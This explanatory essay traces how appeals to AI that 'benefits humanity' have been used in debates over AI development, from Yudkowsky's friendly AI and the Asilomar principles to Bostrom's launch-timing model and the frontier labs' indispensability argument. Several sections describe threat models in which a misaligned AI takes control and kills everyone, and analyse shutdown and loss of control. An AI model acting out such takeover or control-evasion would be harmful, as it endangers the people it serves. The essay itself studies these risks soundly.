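# Appeals to AI that benefits humanity in debates over AI development and risk

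## What the appeal to benefit says and where it came from

More than 900 people, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. They state that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse". Six months later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote that AI which is "not helping humanity and under human control" is not worth pursuing, in a post that Raj (2026) quotes at length in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*. In the same post Nadella wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", and he did not ask for a prohibition.

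Both statements are appeals to benefit. An appeal to benefit is a statement that AI should serve, help or benefit humanity, offered as a reason for or against building or governing something. Hardly anyone in the debate over AI rejects the statement itself, but people disagree about what follows from it. They can do so without contradicting themselves because the statement doesn't specify who counts as humanity, what counts as a benefit, what the benefit is measured against, or who judges.

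### The four open points

"Humanity" can mean everyone alive, most people, or also those not yet born. In a set of principles from 2017, AI researchers wrote that AI should benefit "as many people as possible" and, in the next line, "all of humanity." A technology that made nine people in ten richer and the tenth poorer might meet the first standard but would fail the second.

The meaning of "benefit" is no more settled. Nearly everyone would count curing diseases as a benefit. Automating work is harder to classify, because some people focus on cheaper goods and others on the loss of trades that gave people's lives structure. The researchers of 2017 knew this, and asked how to increase prosperity through automation "while maintaining people's resources and purpose".

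Calling an AI system beneficial also means comparing it with some alternative, which the speaker usually leaves unstated. The alternative might be that nobody builds the system, that the same company builds it five years later with better safeguards, or that a less careful rival builds it first. The same system can look beneficial compared with the last alternative and harmful compared with the other two.

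Someone must then decide whether humanity has benefited. That could be the company, its customers, a court, a legislature or, in some proposals, the AI itself. A company that makes the promise and also judges whether it has kept it has committed itself to very little. Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies use ethical language to look responsible or delay regulation without changing their conduct.

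How much these gaps matter depends on the kind of AI under discussion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a narrower definition in its Charter, which covers only "most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People who think this risk is high will take "benefit humanity" to mean, first of all, avoiding these outcomes, while those who think it is negligible will think of medicine and wages.

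### Friendly AI

The phrase descends from an earlier technical term, "friendly AI." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined it in the early 2000s for superintelligent machines that reliably act on human values. He was worried about a machine that uses each improvement to its own design to make the next one, and soon becomes too capable for anyone to correct. Such a machine could kill people without hating them, if it had a use for the atoms they are made of.

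In a 2008 book chapter, he argued that designers should build a wish not to harm humans into the machine from the start, and should assume that their designs contain mistakes and that the machine will change as it learns. They would therefore need a system of checks that kept working as the machine changed.

He also proposed a target, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would build a first machine, a "seed AI", instead of writing down a list of values. It would study human beings and work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. A second machine would then act on those wishes where they converge. This is an unusually complete appeal to benefit because it defines humanity as all of us, defines benefit as what we would want on reflection, and gives a machine the task of working that out. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman,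 the editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, objected that any such scheme needs both great powers of prediction and consensus on how to value the predicted outcomes. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes converge is only a partial answer to the need for consensus, because it gives no instruction for cases where people would still disagree after reflection, and those may be the cases that matter.

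### The open letter of January 2015

By 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had publicly warned that superhuman AI could end the human race, and some AI researchers thought the press was maligning their field. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded that year to reduce large-scale risks from technology, drafted an open letter and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. According to a Bloomberg report at the time, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, was looking for common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who found the coverage one-sided.

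The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses neither "superintelligence" nor "risk" in its body. Its strongest term for what might go wrong is "pitfalls", which comes right after the hope of eradicating disease and poverty. The signatories observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more work on making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained in a single clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

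That clause narrows the idea a good deal. A system that does what its owner wants is under control, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on the owner. The letter's "we" covers the engineer, the employer and the public at once, which obscures the difference between control and benefit. The research agenda attached to the letter was more exact about the engineering. It covered whether the builders had built the system correctly, whether it was the right system to build, whether it was secure against attack, and whether they could still fix it if they had got it wrong. Its topics ranged from self-driving cars and job losses to the loss of control over a superintelligence, so a researcher could sign the letter out of concern for any one of these and ignore the others.

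In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. When *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, the editor put the number at nearly 7,000. The institute's counter has since passed 11,000. The signatories include Musk; Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares; DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory; the neural-network researchers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

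### OpenAI's founding announcement

Ilya Sutskever signed the letter as a researcher at Google. Eleven months later, on 11 December 2015, he and Greg Brockman announced OpenAI, a non-profit research company that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported that its backers included Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel.

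The appeal now had a new job. In January it had described what a research field ought to study. In December it was the stated purpose of one organisation and a reason for that organisation to exist. The founders also offered a ground for believing them: free of financial obligations, they could "better focus on a positive human impact". On this account the public did not have to judge each product, because the non-profit form removed the main motive for going wrong. (OpenAI later changed both its structure and the wording of its mission.)

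Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted OpenAI's announcement the day it came out. In that version, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted the same words a day later. A copy on OpenAI's own website ends the phrase at "as possible", without "safely". It is unclear when the word disappeared or whether anyone meant anything by the change, and I would not base an accusation on it.

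The two versions differ in substance, though, because "safely" allows whoever judges safety to withhold a system from the public. Without that word, the founders are promising only wide distribution.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to find out whether the field had a shared vision. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected opinions from existing reports, looked for overlap, and condensed them into a list of principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of one, and a final survey measured support for each version. The organisers kept only the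 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

A procedure like this selects for agreement because it drops any wording specific enough to lose the support of one participant in ten. The result is a good record of what the field could agree on but reveals little about its disagreements.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles. The first is that the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Others deal with safety, privacy, shared prosperity and cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners. The last is that developers should build superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that most people hold, and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The list includes no test of compliance and no penalty, and the organisers wrote in the institute's *FLI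 January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the principles would serve as "aspirational goals". To date 5,720 people have signed, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Hassabis, LeCun, Musk, Bengio, Sutskever and Yudkowsky also signed, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Signatories could agree on a principle and still disagree about what it implied. Principle 19, for example, warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was near, which he called a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that.

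Bill Hibbard, who had signed the 2015 letter but was not at the Asilomar meeting, also objected. He argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the list lacked a strong principle on disclosing what advanced systems are for and how they work. The principles do provide for explanations after an AI system causes harm and when one is involved in court decisions. Hibbard's point bears on who judges benefit, since outsiders can hardly assess a system's benefit without knowing its purpose.

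### Russell's technical definition

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the first name on the 2015 letter, tried to give "beneficial" a meaning that an engineer could use. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he blamed the standard way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine gets better and better at achieving it. If the objective omits something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. He proposed three principles in its place, meant as guidance for developers and not as lines of code:

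1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from how they behave.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine could learn about them through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior.

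The second principle is the important one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the person allows the plan only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So a machine that has the goal of doing what the person wants, and is uncertain whether its plan does so, has a reason to ask and to accept being switched off. A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking. The result depends on the person knowing what is good for them and being able to answer easily.

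Russell's three principles settle two of the four open points fairly well. They define benefit as the satisfaction of preferences, and they treat people's behaviour as the evidence for those preferences. They contain no rule for cases where people want incompatible things, though Russell discusses such conflicts elsewhere in the book. They also leave open whether to build the machine. Russell thought economic pressure made further progress inevitable, and wanted safety research to start early for that reason. One might also doubt that behaviour reveals what people want, since people do a great deal that they regret. Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, rejected Russell's starting point, arguing that a machine with general intelligence would have the common sense to temper its goals.

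### How the signatories divided

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this one demanding that laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, followed with a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction that did not call for a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) compared the signatories of the two. Musk had signed only the pause letter, and Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, only the extinction statement. Nobody from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, signed the extinction statement. Bengio signed both, and in 2026 he and Suleyman signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

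Some of these people changed their minds, but they already disagreed in 2015, which is why Tegmark went looking for common ground. Weld's remarks from 2017 also suggest that they had not started out in agreement. The early texts let people with different views of the danger support the same research.

They could do so because the texts left several questions undecided. The 2015 letter contains nothing on how fast to develop AI or whether some systems should never exist. The last Asilomar principle comes closer by setting a condition on building superintelligence, but it doesn't specify who decides when a developer has met it. A reader who thinks no company can meet the condition will read the principle as a prohibition, while an executive who believes his own company serves all humanity will read it as permission. Both could sign in 2017 without giving up much, since neither had a superintelligence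 to build or to stop.

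## The case for building quickly so that benefits are not delayed

The 2015 letter left open how fast AI should be developed. Accelerationists hold that developers should go as fast as they can, because delay does more harm than it prevents. If AI will cure diseases and make people richer, each year of delay means that some people die or stay poor who could have been helped. On this view, anyone who wants to slow development has to justify doing so, while developers need no special justification for building AI.

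### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known early statement of this argument is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies. He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

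He also argues that only better technology can keep wealth growing, because the other sources of growth, more people and more natural resources, have limits. He expects the gains to spread widely, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. That figure is an average, so some people could still lose badly. It is also based on past inventions, and the gains from a technology that replaced most human labour might be divided differently.

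Andreessen argues mainly against the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until its makers show that it is safe. He blames this rule for stopping the spread of nuclear power and thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire.

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI will prevent many deaths and much poverty, and nothing else will do so as soon.
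2. If developers wait a year, these benefits arrive about a year later, and the people who die in that year miss them for good.
3. A year of waiting would not make AI safer by enough to make up for that loss.

Andreessen spends almost the whole manifesto on the benefits and says very little about whether waiting would make AI safer. He lists "existential risk" as one of the names of a "demoralization campaign" and tells readers that their fears are unwarranted. But a reader could accept everything he writes about medicine and still want to wait, if waiting made a catastrophe much less likely.

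The word "murder" is also hard to defend. Regulators hold back new drugs while doctors test them, and some patients die who would have lived if they had got the drug earlier. Few people call the regulators murderers. But the argument doesn't depend on the word, since a preventable death is a loss whoever is to blame.

A Fortune columnist (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. An accelerationist could reply to the first question that the same general-purpose models write software, answer questions and help with biology, so limiting the strongest models would affect medicine too. That reply doesn't apply to specialised medical systems, which developers could keep building during a pause on general ones.

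### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, expects abundance from AI, but his main reason for building superintelligence is to give everyone one of their own, which he expects would help them reach their goals and become who they want to be. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he writes that 200 years ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and that technology has since freed much of humanity to choose its own pursuits. He contrasts his aim with that of unnamed others in the industry who want to automate all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output".

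Zuckerberg therefore leaves each user to judge whether AI is beneficial, by deciding what to use it for. This works best where one person's use doesn't affect anyone else, and it doesn't help with a user who wants to build a weapon. He concedes this when he writes that Meta will have to be careful about which models it makes "open source", meaning free for anyone to download and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read that sentence as a sign that Meta might retreat from open models. The letter also leaves Meta in charge of which superintelligence people get, and Zuckerberg wants that superintelligence to know its users deeply, through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do.

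### A worked example

A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off between delay and extinction risk. Suppose that about 60 million people die each year, that 8.2 billion are alive, and that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 60 million preventable deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Since 60 million is about 0.73% of 8.2 billion, a year's delay would lead to about as many expected deaths among people now alive as an extra 0.73 percentage points of extinction risk.

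If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, waiting saves more lives than the delay loses. If it would cut the risk only to 4.5%, building now is better. The choice depends on how far the risk falls, not on where it starts. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks no amount of work will lower it has no reason to wait a year, though they may well oppose building at all.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death is generous, because some deaths have causes that medicine can't treat, and treatments can take decades to reach poor countries. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and the break-even would fall to 0.073 points. It would fall further if future people count, for example if extinction would also prevent the births of 82 billion people, ten times the present population, and a year's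 delay would not harm them.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even if only the living count | Break-even if 82 billion future people count too |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 points | 0.067 points |
| A tenth | 0.073 points | 0.0067 points |

The smallest of these figures is about one chance in 15,000. People in this debate put the risk from AI anywhere between almost nothing and near certainty, and nobody can estimate it finely enough to decide from this calculation whether to wait. The calculation does show how little a year's delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

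Counting lives also leaves out how many years each person would gain or lose. Many of those who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases but not ageing, each might gain ten years, whereas the average living person would lose about forty to extinction. The break-even would then fall by three quarters, from 0.73 points to about 0.18. The argument is much stronger if AI also stops people from ageing, because then someone saved at 85 has as much to gain as someone of 20.

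### Bostrom on the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many readers to existential risk from AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a heart patient who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Doing nothing is also unsafe, because about 170,000 people die every day.

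His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means any *x* below about 97%.

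The 97% is striking, but it depends on there being only two options. Once people can also wait, what matters is how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and Bostrom derives a formula for the best waiting time:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. Putting some values into the formula gives these waiting times:

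| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Even after a long wait, the risk can remain high. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and lowers that risk by 10% a year waits 9.4 years and then launches with a 19% chance.

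A simplification in Bostrom's model makes delays of a year or two look worse than they are, by counting roughly three times as many deaths as actually happen. The model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so that the average remaining lifespan is 40 years. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means 205 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year.

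Bostrom adds that the best launch date is later if people are averse to gambling with their lives, and earlier if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI to test, then slow after they solve the easier problems. Waiting a few months when that AGI first exists would therefore be more useful than waiting a few months now. He advises an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly towards AGI, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment.

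He acknowledges that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor launching sooner. This may be the most serious moral point on the accelerationist side, because calls for patience often come from people who would be harmed less by a delay.

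### Who counts, and who consented

All of Bostrom's results concern people alive today. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left it for later work that "might never get done". In 2003 he had shown that if future generations count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), points to the same split between private and common interest. Binder was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who valued only their own survival should accept a higher risk.

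Readers who debated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with Bostrom on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether it was reasonable to leave out future people. One critic thought this choice decides the answer before the modelling begins, since people alive now care what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom replied that he didn't claim the perspective was correct, only that it might be part of a correct view, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. He is probably right about governments, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any, and his calculation gives that concern no weight.

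Other commenters questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to escape ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far. Another critic pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as a world in which a few people permanently control both superintelligence and everyone else. The surgery comparison leaves out such outcomes, because the worst outcome for the patient is death.

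Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. He thinks that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but not everyone, since requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. He is guessing about people's preferences, but a vote would show if he is wrong, and an accelerationist who believes that the public would choose the gamble has little reason to avoid one.

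Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He added in a subheading that a pause might make sense near the end but would be risky. A commenter on LessWrong had predicted that people would use the paper this way, remembering its surgery analogy and slogan but forgetting its assumptions.

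### Small risks of extinction

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that even a small risk of extinction outweighs the harm of delay, because extinction would end everything, including the benefits of AI that a delay would only postpone. If delay does reduce the risk, the worked example supports their argument when future people count or when AI would prevent only some deaths. It supports the argument less clearly if AI would end ageing and only people now alive count.

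In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a benevolent planner who can develop AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. The economy grows explosively if the AI shares human goals, but if it doesn't, it may take control and kill everyone. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the AI at all if the risk can't be brought to zero.

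Growiec and Prettner are more cautious than Bostrom largely because extra money does people less and less good. Someone who already has enough to eat, a home and good health gains little from becoming a thousand times richer and would be foolish to risk death for it. Their caution disappears only if wellbeing can rise without limit as wealth grows. Extra years of life don't lose their value so quickly, and as Bostrom notes, the economist Charles Jones had earlier found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Wealth is therefore a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, and the accelerationist case depends mostly on medical benefits.

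Accelerationists answer that the deaths from disease are real while the risk from AI is speculation. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, just after the heads of several frontier laboratories called for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he allowed that the authorities "can put guardrails" on new technologies but complained that "negative forces" were exaggerating dangers that might never materialise. Nobody has observed either an extinction caused by AI or a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and the deaths from disease count against delay only if AI will prevent them.

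### Winning the race

The other common answer is that a pause would let someone else take the lead, which has been the Trump administration's main argument from the start. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes a January 2025 executive order that aims for American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing", competitiveness and national security. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris the next month that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it takes off.

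In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the administration compares AI to the space race and promises a "golden age of human flourishing" for the American people, a narrower group than humanity. The administration could reply that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, and that new medicines would spread abroad anyway.

But that reply weakens the race argument. If medicines spread across borders, a cure found in Shanghai would save patients in Ohio too. Someone who cares only about the victims of delay should welcome the earliest cure, whoever finds it. Losing the race would be a disaster only if the winner withheld the benefits or used its power against others. Andreessen does make this further assumption, claiming that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals and leave everyone worse off. The assumption may well be true, but it is about war and power, and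 the number of people who die of cancer each year is not evidence for it.

By 2026 Trump was relying mostly on the argument about competition with China. ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’: Trump Brushes Aside AI Doomsday Fears* quotes him as having no concerns about AI itself, only about failing to win. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he thought winning would help to address the risks, and that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also attributes his refusal to slow down to the competition with China. Winning could help with some risks, for instance by letting the American government set safety standards that others follow, but it would not make a system controllable if its builders didn't know how to control it. Trump also put the American lead at about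 a year. If he is right, there is some time to spend on safety.

### What a pause could buy

Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for the leading AI developer to use part of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. He is warier of pauses that governments impose. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones, and an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Chips and methods might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once it ended. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent.

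In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates how a leading AI laboratory could use a delay in development. He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The group also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so Gan allows at most twelve months of delay. In his main scenario, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of that power for the same development research, instead of half, and can keep using much of the rest for safety research.

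If safety research is just productive enough for Gan's plan to meet both its monthly risk limit and its deadline, the plan cuts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 75% to 8%. Customers get none of the value of AI services in the first two years and lose 13% of it over the full five. In the worked example above, a year's delay was as bad for people alive today as a 0.73-point increase in extinction risk. If slightly more than 1% of the losses of control prevented by the plan's 67-point reduction would have ended in extinction, the lower risk would make up for the delay.

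An accelerationist can reasonably reject the 75%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides little, keeping the danger within the same limit could require years of delay. His model also gives accelerationists an argument against slowing down without doing more safety research. In the model, part of the danger comes from each step to a stronger system, however slowly a laboratory takes it, and part comes from every month that a dangerous system is already running. A laboratory that only slows down still takes all the same steps and spends more months exposed.

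## The laboratories' case that careful companies should build it

Andreessen and Trump want speed partly because they think people exaggerate the dangers of AI. The heads of the frontier laboratories can't argue that way, because many of them have warned of those dangers themselves. Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bove (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". OpenAI kept building AI, so someone in Altman's position has to explain why people who think it might kill everyone should make it. The usual explanation is that less careful people would make it otherwise.

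Altman made this argument in July 2025 when the comedian Theo Von, on his podcast, asked him whether AI development should slow down. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, and those most mindful of AI's effects on society could lose control over its fate. OpenAI's Charter had already claimed that the company needed to be at the cutting edge to have any real influence over those effects.

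This is the argument from indispensability. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not this company does.
2. AGI could bring very large benefits.
3. How well it turns out depends on who is in front.
4. This company is more careful than the ones that would otherwise be in front.

The company concludes that it should build AGI and stay near the lead.

The first premise weakens the second as a reason for building. If AGI is coming anyway, so are its benefits, and patients will get their cures from another company. If this company's work makes the cures arrive sooner, it will bring the dangers sooner too. The size of the benefits is therefore a reason to want somebody to build AGI well, but the case for this company depends on whether the leading company's conduct matters and whether this one would lead better than others.

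The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that one more competitor doesn't make the race more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company builds AGI first and 5% if a careful one does, and that the careful company has a 30% chance of getting there first if it joins the race. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 10% to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%. But another well-funded rival may make everyone hurry. If the hurry adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 10.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these numbers, joining reduces the risk only if the hurry adds less than 1.5 points.

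### Whether AGI is coming anyway

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on how AI could improve the world, Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because of "powerful market forces". Because the risks are not settled in advance, he thinks Anthropic can do more good by working on them than by advertising the benefits. Altman sounded more certain in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he posted the month before. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes him as writing that "deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems".

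The premise combines two empirical claims. The first is that current methods will lead to AGI. A long period of rising spending on models that hardly improved would count against it, but nothing like that has happened since 2024. The second is about what everyone else would do if this company stopped, and progress in the technology is no evidence for it. If a few companies hold most of the chips, money and expertise, they could delay AGI considerably by stopping together, even though none could alone. When Amodei and other laboratory heads called for pacing in September 2026, they were treating speed as something the industry could choose. The premise is therefore a much more plausible excuse for a single company than for all of them.

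### How large the benefits might be

Amodei uses "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. His main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. He also thinks researchers could have made many of these discoveries sooner. Biologists knew in the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

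Amodei also lists what could hold such a system back: the speed of cells and experiments, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and the limits of physics. That makes his claim easier to test. If much better models produced many more ideas for drugs, but new treatments reached patients no faster, the benefits would be smaller than he expects.

He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 a head would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years even if the population stayed the same. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace and democracy by default. He also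 grants that his vision includes political choices that not everyone will share, so evidence alone can't settle whether all of it would be a benefit.

### Whether it matters who is in front

Altman, talking to Von, focused on which company led, but Amodei is more concerned about which countries do. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He calls this an "entente strategy" and hopes it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they seemed to have when the Soviet Union collapsed.

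Even if Amodei is right, democracies can lead in AI without Anthropic being ahead of Google, or OpenAI ahead of either. His argument might support export controls on chips, but it gives Americans little reason to prefer one American laboratory to another.

A careful leader could make a difference if it spent its lead on safety research, as in Gan's model, or if rivals copied its precautions. The premise would look weak if competitors released similar systems without those precautions a few months later, because the leader's care would protect people only until then. It would also look weak if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, because a careful company could then fail as badly as a careless one.

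### Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how people would keep control of a system that is always getting smarter. He adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to contain such systems all the time, so one careful company in the lead would not be enough.

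So he proposes to build "humanist superintelligence" instead, which he defines as very advanced AI that always works in service of "people and humanity more generally". It would tackle particular problems and have limits on how much it can do by itself. His best example is a Microsoft system that he reports solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for its readers, while human doctors solve about 20% at most. A system that excels at diagnosis but can do little else should be easier to contain than one that excels at everything.

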